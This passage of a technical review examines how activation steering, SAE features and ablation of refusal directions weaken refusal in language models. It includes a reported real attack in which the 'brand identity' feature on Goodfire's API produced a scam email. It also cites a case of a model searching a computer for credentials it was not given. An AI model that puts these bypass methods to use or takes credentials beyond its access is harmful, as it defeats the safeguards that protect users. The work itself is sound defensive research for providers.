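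In about 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which suggests Haiku usually still had the information. The researchers traced the problem to the model's attention to earlier tokens. A feature they named "refuse and redirect" interacted with features that detect harm, and this made the model less likely to pick up the correct answer. Steering against "refuse and redirect" alone restored accuracy to 93%.

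Steering against the harm-detection feature did not reliably have the same effect. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over many features and layers, while its response to that harm depends more heavily on one feature. This would be a problem for providers, because a model could recognize a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. But the researchers present the work as preliminary, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than writing detailed instructions, so a feature that restores correct choices might not disable refusal in longer answers.

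#### Results from 2026

Some results from newer models fit the toy model less neatly. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful system prompts, although the edit did not target refusal. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it detects a test. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case the edit removed something it also needs in ordinary use.

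Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports almost the reverse of the scam-email result. In one test, the model was searching a computer for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" strongly reduced the searching, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case because the model went about its task by ordinary means.

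In some other tests, moderately increasing such features made bad behavior more common, while a larger increase brought refusal back. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the forbidden action and the idea that it is wrong. A moderate increase may activate only the first, and a larger one both. These tests looked at the model's own actions during a task, not its responses to harmful requests from users, so steering might affect refusal of those requests differently.

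The toy model can't reproduce this pattern because, along any one vector, its refusal score only rises or only falls as the edit gets stronger. Testing the strongest permitted edit in each direction would therefore reveal the worst case. In a real model, an intermediate strength may be the most dangerous, and a provider that tests only the extremes could miss it.

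## Is refusal one direction or many?

If refusal depends on one direction, a provider can find that direction and stop users from changing it, but if it depends on several, a user might disable refusal through one that the provider missed. Arditi and colleagues showed that ablating one direction is enough to suppress refusal, but they did not show that it is the only direction that works.

### A cone of refusal directions

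In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other directions that cause refusal when added and suppress it when ablated. They found cones of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every direction formed by mixing a few basic directions in non-negative amounts.

Suppose a toy model refuses when the first two numbers in its activation add up to more than 5. A harmful request produces (4, 4, 2), whose first two numbers add up to 8, so the model refuses. Ablating (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 4, 2), and ablating (0, 1, 0) leaves (4, 0, 2). Ablating a mixture of the two directions, (0.6, 0.8, 0), leaves about (0.6, −0.5, 2). Each edit ends the refusal because it brings the sum of the first two numbers below 5. If the provider protected only (1, 0, 0), a user could still end the refusal by subtracting 4 from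 the second number.

The cones had up to five basic directions in every model tested. The researchers ablated 256 directions from each cone, one at a time, and found that the weakest had much less effect in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the model with 14 billion weights, compared with 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion). If that trend continues, the largest closed models could have even more refusal directions to protect, but the comparison stopped at 14 billion weights.

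A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The toy model has only one, the total of two numbers. Showing that two directions are at right angles is also weak evidence, because later layers can mix them. Suppose another model's next layer subtracts half the second number from the first, and the model refuses if the result is greater than 2. It refuses at (4, 0, 2), where the result is 4. Adding 5 to the second number gives (4, 5, 2). The first number is still 4, but the next layer reduces it to 1.5, so the model no longer refuses.

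Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in real models. Ablating a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one also weakened the standard one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer they check.

The researchers still found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating more of these together suppressed refusal more effectively, up to a point, while combining standard directions from different layers brought no improvement. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part, at least in that model. The search may also have missed some directions, because it used the same target answers for each one. The researchers could not rule out other regions that control refusal.

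### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens added after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

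To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers added a question to each harmless request about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although such steering normally makes a model refuse. The refusal direction therefore seems to control the model's response more than its judgment of harm.

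Some jailbreaks exploit this separation by weakening the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. The harmfulness signal also survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) trains a model to couple the two directions, though it aims to resist prompt-based attacks.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied refusal across seven categories of harm in a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. Some SAE features mattered for every category, and others only for some. Suppressing the shared features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) disabled refusal more effectively than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category.

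The specific features seemed to act earlier, by activating the shared ones. Suppressing the specific features reduced the activity of the shared ones by about half in both models. Suppressing random sets with 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This matches what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for particular dangers fed into more general ones. But Yeo and colleagues considered only features close to the refusal direction, so they could have missed parts of the refusal process that point in other directions.

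### Features that wake when others are suppressed

Finding the active refusal features is not enough to disable refusal if the model has backup features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of SAE features whose removal made the same two models answer harmful requests. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features in these sets were inactive when the model read the request, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma.

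When the researchers removed only the active features and left the inactive ones alone, the harmful compliance rate fell from 70% to about 43% in Llama and from 33% to about 12% in Gemma. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, so they concluded that suppressing some features causes others to switch on and restore the refusal. This is called the hydra effect.

Suppose a model refuses when the values of features A and B add up to more than 2. A is normally 4 and B is 0, but if A falls below 3, B rises to keep the sum at 3. Removing A raises B to 3, and removing B leaves A at 4, so the model still refuses in either case. It stops refusing only when both are removed. A provider that tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

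Backup features make refusal harder to disable by accident, since a user who suppresses one may leave the others working. They also make it harder to list everything that needs protection. About 31% of the backup features in Llama had descriptions related to punctuation and programming, so searching a catalogue for words like "refusal" or "danger" would have missed them.

The number of backups may depend on the SAE. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. One SAE might split an internal signal into several features that another would combine. The experiment therefore shows that a list of active features is incomplete, but it is weaker evidence about how many separate refusal mechanisms the model has.

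### How different directions can have the same effect

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of 11 refusal categories, seems to support both the one-direction and the many-direction view. It covers harmful requests and ones that are ambiguous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The researchers computed a direction for each category in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma, where they compared the directions in detail, two of them typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions computed from different samples of the same category usually scored above 0.95, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences between categories.

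Steering toward refusal along these directions nevertheless had similar effects. By design, each model initially refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones in the test set. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. Other models had exceptions, such as Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on refusal rates. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. Some produced warnings about harm, while others made the model explain that it was only a text-based AI.

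Ablation, by contrast, worked much better with a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories than with any one category's direction. On a pool of harmful requests that the models normally refused, ablating the mixed direction ended 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Ablating one category's direction ended between 0% and 14% in Gemma, 14% and 39% in Llama, and 1% and 74% in Qwen.

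These findings are compatible if the directions share a common part. Suppose a toy model refuses when the first number in its activation is greater than 2, while the other two numbers affect only the style of the refusal. One category has the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another has v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is only 0.36, but both have 0.6 as their first number. The table shows what happens when a user adds or ablates them.

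| Starting activation | Edit | Result | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: (1, 0, 0) | Add 5 × u | (4, 4, 0) | Yes |
| Harmless: (1, 0, 0) | Add 5 × v | (4, 0, 4) | Yes, in another style |
| Harmful: (4, 0, 0) | Ablate u | (2.56, −1.92, 0) | Yes |
| Harmful: (4, 0, 0) | Ablate v | (2.56, 0, −1.92) | Yes |
| Harmful: (4, 0, 0) | Ablate the average of u and v, scaled to length 1 | (1.88, −1.41, −1.41) | No |

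Adding either direction works because a large enough push raises the first number past the threshold. Ablation removes only what lies along the chosen direction, so ablating u or v leaves too much of the first number behind. Averaging u and v keeps the part they share and dilutes their stylistic parts, which differ, so ablating the average removes more of what controls refusal.

SAE features in Gemma and Llama support this explanation. The researchers found a small core of features active across all the categories and many others tied to particular subjects or styles. This explanation may also help account for why Arditi and colleagues' single direction worked so well, since they computed it from harmful requests in several datasets.

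A direction can be unsafe to offer even if ablating it does little to reduce refusal. In the toy model, ablating u did not end the refusal, but subtracting 5 × u from the harmful activation gives (1, −4, 0), which does. The study steered only toward refusal, so it did not test whether subtracting each category's direction would end refusals in real models.

Some kinds of refusal may be more separate. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared Gemma's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal details about itself, such as its system prompt. The directions for these two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals to reveal details about itself at 100%. Suppressing features linked to questions about the model cut the latter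 from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

The study used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category. The model also revealed less than the drop to 35% suggests, because it often gave an evasive answer instead of an explicit refusal. Still, the result suggests that a provider could protect refusals of dangerous requests while leaving its confidential instructions less well protected.

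### Reasoning models

The experiments so far mostly involved models that begin their answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the request. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect whether the model refuses.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another more than answers from different chains, so refusal was not settled before the chain began.

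In one model trained to reason by imitating a larger model's output, the first sentence of the chain of thought sometimes determined whether the model refused. Two openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite decisions. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the decision developed more gradually.

Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. This loss might make an edited model less useful for difficult tasks, but it is too small to serve as a safeguard.

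In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of steering from that of the chain of thought. They tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 JailbreakBench requests that it normally refused.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | No | 0% |
| Original, written without steering | Yes | 39% to 43%, depending on the direction used |
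| None | Yes | 70% |
| New, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New, written under steering | No | 48% |

The original chain of thought helped the model resist steering, probably because it often contained ethical reasons to refuse. When the researchers also steered the model while it wrote the chain, that protection disappeared. The chain written under steering raised compliance to 48% even after they turned steering off. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't test the model with both the chain and steering removed, so removing the chain may have weakened refusal by itself.

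The 94% figure is the most relevant to a provider, because a steering interface that edits every token would also edit the chain of thought. Allowing edits only during the final answer might reduce the risk, but about 40% compliance would still be a serious failure. All these figures come from one small model, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 answers, so the large differences are more informative than the gap between 39% and 43%.

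### What a provider would need to protect

If the single-direction account were right, a provider could measure the refusal direction and block edits along it. The study of 11 categories suggests computing that direction from many kinds of refusal, because a direction based on one category may capture only part of what the categories share. The provider would also need to repeat the measurement for each new model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of open-model releases and found that, after direction-based removal, the newer release refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one.

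If refusal is controlled by a cone of directions, the provider has to protect several of them. Each additional protected direction rules out some edits that legitimate users could make, and the provider cannot be sure it has found every direction. It also cannot assume that an edit orthogonal to all the protected directions is safe, because later layers may turn that edit into a change in refusal. The provider would have to check an edit's effect throughout the model, whether its projection filter was narrow or wide.

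If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a user could bypass a protected refusal mechanism by weakening the model's recognition of harm, so that nothing triggers a refusal. But the separation also gives the provider another way to detect misuse, because an activation probe could check for signs of harm even after an edit had suppressed refusal. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, and on one model it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for a text classifier. They did not design it for users who can edit activations, who might be able to suppress the harmfulness signal too.

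Redundancy mainly affects testing. A catalogue of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, even if each feature is tested at only one strength. A provider could test every feature separately but not every combination, so it might have to limit how many features a user can change at once.

With a reasoning model, the provider has to protect the chain of thought as well as the answer. It could block edits while the model writes the chain, or check the finished chain before the model answers. If users can steer both, a test that steers only the answer would underestimate the risk.

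## Can steering toward something harmless weaken refusal?

The edits in the last two sections mostly targeted refusal itself, but steering toward something harmless can also weaken it. The toy model's "formal tone" vector ended a refusal by accident, and researchers have found the same kind of side effect in real models. A provider that forbids only edits aimed at refusal may therefore still see it weaken when users steer toward a formal tone or a particular bridge. The size of the effect varies greatly from one vector to another, and the main studies disagree about its cause.

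### Random vectors and everyday features

Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B in 1,000 random directions and, separately, with 1,000 features from Goodfire's published SAE for that model. They tested each direction and feature on the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, none of which the unsteered model answered harmfully. At the moderate steering strength they chose, Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 1%.

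Steering with features for recognizable concepts was about as risky as steering with random vectors. In both cases, the model answered 4.6% of the requests harmfully on average. Random vectors had a similar effect on Qwen 2.5 7B (3.8%).

Individual features differed much more than the averages suggest. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led to at least one harmful answer, and the strongest led to 35. Goodfire's labels for the most effective ones included "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", "providing a list of options" and "brand identity", so a blocklist of features with alarming labels would have missed these three.

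The figure of 817 sounds worse than it is, because each feature had 100 chances to break a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, about 990 of the 1,000 features would have broken at least one. The automatic judge's false alarms also inflate the count, with about one for every four features. Some features that seemed to break a single refusal may have broken none, but errors at that rate can't explain a feature that broke 35.

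The 4.6% average may understate the risk. Weakening refusal does no harm if a customer steers toward a brand's voice and never sends a harmful request, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying other features. The rate also depends heavily on the topic of the request. Random steering made Llama answer 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm.

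A provider can't clear a feature in advance by testing it on a handful of requests, because a feature that broke refusals in one category of harm was usually little more likely than average to break them in another. Testing 1,000 features on 100 requests takes 100,000 answers for just one steering strength at one layer. Korznikov and colleagues also found that some combined vectors weakened refusal across many more requests than single vectors did.

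### The "brand identity" feature on a public service

To test whether the problem occurred outside the lab, the researchers used Goodfire's public API to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the "brand identity" feature at the service's default settings. The model gave harmful answers to several JailbreakBench requests, including one for a scam email. Goodfire had said it filtered requests and answers, but these answers still reached the researchers.

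A reviewer would have had little reason to remove this feature from the catalogue, since a company might well want to control how strongly a model's writing reflects its brand. The researchers also didn't need to upload a vector or exceed a limit.

In some answers, the model began with a disclaimer and then supplied what the user had asked for. In others, it presented the harmful content as fiction or as a thought experiment. A judge that looks for refusal phrases could mistake the disclaimers for refusals. The case shows that steering toward a harmless-looking feature can break refusal on a real service, but five published examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

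### Behavior vectors and the refusal direction

Many developers make steering vectors from examples of a behavior rather than from SAE features. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for nine behaviors, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness, and awareness of being an AI. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations on two opposite answers to the same multiple-choice question, averaged over many questions.

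They applied the vectors to six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion weights. On plainly worded JailbreakBench requests, steering usually changed the harmful compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. The changes were much larger when they put the requests into two simple jailbreak templates from 2023. The attack success rate rose by as much as 57 points for some vectors and fell by as much as 50 for others.

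It was hard to predict a vector's effect from its label. Steering toward sycophancy generally made the models easier to jailbreak, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems surprisingly made them harder to jailbreak. Steering away from a behavior roughly reversed the effect of steering toward it.

The angle between the vector and the refusal direction, measured by cosine similarity, was a much better predictor of the attack success rate. Cosine similarity is negative when two directions point against each other. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to raise the attack success rate, and vectors that pointed along it tended to lower the rate. For one of the templates, cosine similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors (R²) in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest Qwen model. For the other template and for plain requests,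 it accounted for 61% to 98% across all six models.

Larger models may be more sensitive to overlap. Under the first template, lowering a vector's cosine similarity by 0.1 added about 13 points to the attack success rate per unit of steering strength in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 19 points in the 32-billion-parameter one.

Each of these calculations rests on only nine vectors, so one or two unusual vectors could change the result considerably. But harmless requests showed the same pattern. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed against refusal reduced false refusals, and one that pointed along it sharply increased them. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction also made the vector's effect on safety smaller, though far from zero, so this overlap appears to be only one of the causes of the damage.

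### When the provider does the steering

A provider can weaken its model's refusal even if it never offers a steering interface. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a provider steers its own model to make it more useful and attackers can send only text. The paper tests Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, all older models.

One vector was meant to reduce needless refusals, and it cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. Another was meant to get the models to answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and it raised Llama 2's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%.

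The researchers then sent the models 400 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard test set. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made an automated jailbreak method more effective against Llama 2, raising its success rate from 77% of requests to 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

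The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result because the researchers made the compliance vector by reversing a refusal vector. Although that vector came entirely from harmless instructions, it still made the model decline less. The JSON vector is better evidence that an unrelated goal can weaken refusal.

Xiong and colleagues think the first few words of an answer explain much of the effect. A model that is about to refuse normally opens with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from it. A model steered toward JSON tends to open with a bracket instead, and the most natural continuation is then an answer. Their finding that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens supports this explanation. The "brand identity" answers also fit, since all five published examples opened with a note instead of an apology.

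Their results also depend heavily on the judge. On a different set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. After compliance steering, those rates fell to 11% and 30%, drops of 14 and 56 points.

Some of this damage seems avoidable. The researchers rebuilt the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. With the new vector, Llama 3 complied with 5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 36% with the original vector in the same test. The new vector still reduced needless refusals. When the researchers used the automated jailbreak method, attacks succeeded 76% of the time with the new vector, 93% with the original, and 73% without steering.

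A provider that tests its steering only on plainly worded harmful requests may miss that it has weakened refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, compared five ways of steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests, using models with up to 8 billion weights. The steered models largely kept refusing plainly worded harmful requests but became substantially easier to jailbreak, even when the researchers built the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

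### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could cause the same problem in a model that hadn't been fine-tuned this way. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, measured the average change in their activations, and added that change to the original models as a vector.

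The table shows how often each model gave a coherent, harmful answer to 313 requests from Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT test.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (coding version) | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
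| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

The steered model did worse in every case than the fine-tuned model that supplied the vector. These rates include any answer that scored above zero for usefulness, so a slightly helpful answer counts as much as a detailed one.

This experiment shows that a vector's effects can extend beyond its apparent subject. A provider that judged this vector by its origin might expect the model to write bad code but not to help with fraud. Insecure code isn't harmless, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a harmless vector would do. The study is also weaker evidence of emergent misalignment than its title suggests. That term usually refers to bad behavior on open-ended questions, which a model can show while still refusing direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues tested direct harmful requests, so they mostly measured a loss of refusal.

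They also made a vector from fine-tuning on secure code. When they added it to the 27-billion-weight Qwen model at the same strength and in the same layers, the model gave no harmful answers to 613 requests from two test sets, and nearly all its answers were coherent. So steering at a strength that can do serious damage weakens refusal in some directions but not others.

This is also the only one of these studies to use models from 2026. Most of the others used models released in 2023 or 2024 with 32 billion weights or fewer, though Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering also weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 70B. The nearest evidence from a closed model is a single example, the scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

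### Why the studies disagree about overlap

Li and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction predicted how much damage a vector would do, but Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap in their most damaging vectors. Among their 30 most harmful features, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.027, and for the feature that broke 35 refusals it was 0.005. This model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

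Both findings can be true, since overlap may explain why some behavior vectors are worse than others, while vectors without overlap do damage in another way. Korznikov and colleagues also checked only their most harmful features, so they couldn't tell whether overlap generally separates harmful features from harmless ones. But a provider still needs to know how vectors without overlap do damage, and several differences between the studies might explain this.

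**Type of vector.** Behavior vectors come from comparing answers an assistant might give, so they could easily pick up something about agreeing or declining, which a random vector almost never would. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but a follow-up study, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), suggests that the model matters too. It tested behavior vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Korznikov and colleagues had tested their features. Steering Llama toward a behavior and steering it away both weakened safety. If the vectors' overlap with refusal were the only cause, the two should have had opposite effects, which is roughly what happened in two Qwen models. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered Llama's average attack success rate only from 12.5% to 10.8%, compared with 1.5% without steering.

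The choice of model can't be the full explanation either. Random vectors also weakened refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, where Li and colleagues had found overlap to be an excellent predictor, so both kinds of damage can apparently occur in the same model.

Li and Kasneci steered Llama at three evenly spaced strengths. On plain requests, steering toward the behaviors raised the harmful compliance rate by 0.4 points at the lowest strength, 8 at the middle one and 24 at the highest. A strong push in any direction might disrupt refusal. For example, each layer in these models rescales an activation to a standard size before processing it, so a large push could shrink the part of the activation that refusal depends on.

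Suppose a toy model rescales every activation to length 5, then refuses if the first number is greater than 2. A harmful request produces (5, 0), so the model refuses. Adding 12 to the second number gives (5, 12), which has length 13. Rescaling it to length 5 gives about (1.9, 4.6), so the model no longer refuses. The edit was at right angles to the refusal direction, but rescaling then shrank the first number below the threshold. Subtracting 12 would have had the same effect, which matches what Li and Kasneci saw in Llama. This is only a hypothesis, and it would not explain why the secure-code vector did no damage.

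Overlap with the refusal direction can't explain the weakened refusal, even when the steering is stronger. At a cosine similarity of 0.005, adding a vector 100 units long shifts the model's activations by only half a unit along the refusal direction.

Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering did the most damage in early and middle layers and much less in late ones. They suggest that it disrupts the computation that determines whether the model refuses, rather than suppressing the result. Because later layers can mix directions, an edit could weaken the refusal direction in those layers even if the overlap measured where the edit is applied is close to zero.

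**Other refusal directions.** Several distinct directions give comparable control over safety refusals, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* also found, so a feature that doesn't oppose the standard direction might still oppose another. Li and Kasneci concluded that the standard direction may not be the one most responsible for a vector's damage. Korznikov and colleagues compared their features with only one direction.

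**Attack prompts.** Jailbreak templates explain much of the difference in the size of the effects, but not the disagreement about overlap, since overlap also predicted the effects on plain requests. Nor are the effects on plain requests always small. In Li and Kasneci's tests, behavior vectors raised Qwen 2.5 7B's harmful compliance rate on plain requests by at most 2 points, while the attack success rate under one template rose by 27 points. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered the same model toward corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and shutdown, and its harmful compliance rate on plain requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. They used different requests and counted every non-refusal as a success, which may explain part of the difference from Li and Kasneci's result.

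To settle the question, researchers would need to test random vectors, SAE features and behavior vectors on the same model, with the same requests, layers and edit sizes. They would also need to measure each edit's overlap with several refusal directions, both at the edited layer and in later layers. For now, a provider can treat a vector that points strongly against the refusal direction as a warning, but low overlap doesn't prove that a vector is safe.

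## Can a provider block the features tied to refusal?

A provider that offers a catalogue of SAE features can use a feature blocklist to stop users from steering some of them, and the obvious candidates are those that help produce refusals. A blocklist only makes sense if users can't upload their own vectors, because uploading a blocked feature's direction has the same effect as choosing it from the catalogue.

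Deciding which features to block is the hard part, because an SAE can have from tens of thousands to millions of them, too many for people to study one by one. A provider can sort them by their labels, by how closely their directions align with the refusal direction, or by how steering them affects refusals.

### Sorting features by label

A provider can easily search the feature labels, but they are based on the texts that activate a feature and may not describe what the feature does when a user turns it up. Goodfire checked its labels only by testing whether a model could use them to tell texts that activated a feature from texts that didn't, so the check didn't cover the effects of turning a feature up either.

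Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well they reflected the input and how strongly they influenced the output, and found that few scored high on both. Early-layer features mostly reflected the input, while late-layer features mostly influenced the output. One early feature was active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if it had just read "primary", instead of writing about primary things.

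Labels can mislead in closed models too. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while turning up a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature didn't appear to be active on texts about immigration, so its label didn't indicate this effect.

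Even an accurate label may not show that strengthening a feature can weaken refusal. When Korznikov and colleagues strengthened a "Portuguese" feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered in Portuguese, as intended, but it also complied with a harmful request that it had previously refused.

### What Goodfire removed

Goodfire's catalogue is the best-documented example of a provider removing features for safety. The company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It took out about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those for Llama 3.3 70B, but these figures include dead features, which never activate, so they don't show how many features the company considered harmful. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had learned from the chat logs they were trained on.

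Removing a feature for graphic violence stops users from making an answer gorier, but they can still weaken refusal through other features. The features that control refusal most directly may have nothing to do with violence or crime. In the Llama model that Yeo and colleagues studied, these features related to ideas such as compliance and approval.

Blocking users from steering features about harmful subjects gives refusal some indirect protection, because a model uses some of these features to recognize harmful requests, and suppressing them can weaken refusal. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed them, the probability that an answer would begin with "I", a common first word in refusals, dropped by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by only 0.06 and 0.04.

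That protection has a large gap. According to the model card for Goodfire's Llama 3.1 8B SAE, the company removed "toxic features" before releasing it. Korznikov and colleagues took their 1,000 features from the released SAE, and 817 of them still broke at least one refusal.

### Sorting features by direction

A provider can also measure the cosine similarity between each feature's direction and the refusal direction, then block every feature above a chosen cutoff. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any answers. The rule has to cover both features that point along the refusal direction, which a user could suppress, and features that point against it, which a user could turn up.

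Yeo and colleagues found that choosing the features closest to the refusal direction worked well in Llama but failed in Gemma, probably because this method favoured features from one layer. It also misses features that weaken refusal but don't align with that direction, such as the most damaging ones in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. A provider could identify more refusal features by starting from several kinds of refusal, since some of these features are specialised.

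The catalogue may not include everything that controls refusal, because SAEs miss part of the model's computation. Users can't select unlisted features, but editing a listed one may still disrupt the unlisted part of the refusal computation in later layers.

Redundancy is another problem, since a model may have backup features that a list of active refusal features leaves out. Goodfire also found groups of "echo" features that were active on similar texts. Turning up one feature was usually enough to produce a behavior, but preventing one often required setting several features to negative values. So even an incomplete blocklist might stop users from suppressing refusal, because they couldn't turn down all the echo features. It would be less effective against users who override refusal by turning up a single unblocked feature.

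### What it would cost to test every feature

The most direct way to find these features is to steer each one, send the model harmful requests and count how many refusals disappear. Testing 50,000 features on 100 requests requires 5 million answers for a single steering strength. If each answer costs half a cent to generate and judge, the test would cost $25,000, or $150,000 for three strengths in each direction. A large AI company could easily afford that. For a dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the same six tests would cost about $102 million.

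A feature that breaks refusals can also pass a test by chance. If it breaks 1% of refusals, and the results for different requests are independent, it has about a 37% chance of breaking none in a test of 100 requests.

The provider then has to decide how many refusals a feature can break before blocking it. Blocking every feature that broke even one would remove most of the 1,000 that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Blocking only those that broke at least five would still remove 353 according to the paper's text, or 668 according to one of its figure captions. Either way, the provider would lose at least a third of the features, including many with legitimate uses.

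Predicting a feature's side effects without steering it could help a provider decide where to look first. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this using statistics such as how much other features crowd the feature's direction. Duan measured how consistently 300 features in each of four open models affected the output, and how much they disturbed other features. The predictions beat simple baselines, but the most useful statistics differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed other features less, but their effects were no more consistent. Duan didn't measure refusal, so this method couldn't show that a feature is safe.

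Testing combinations of features would cost far more than testing single features. At half a cent per answer, testing every pair of 50,000 features on 100 requests would cost about $625 million, even at one strength per feature.

### Two permitted edits can add up to a forbidden one

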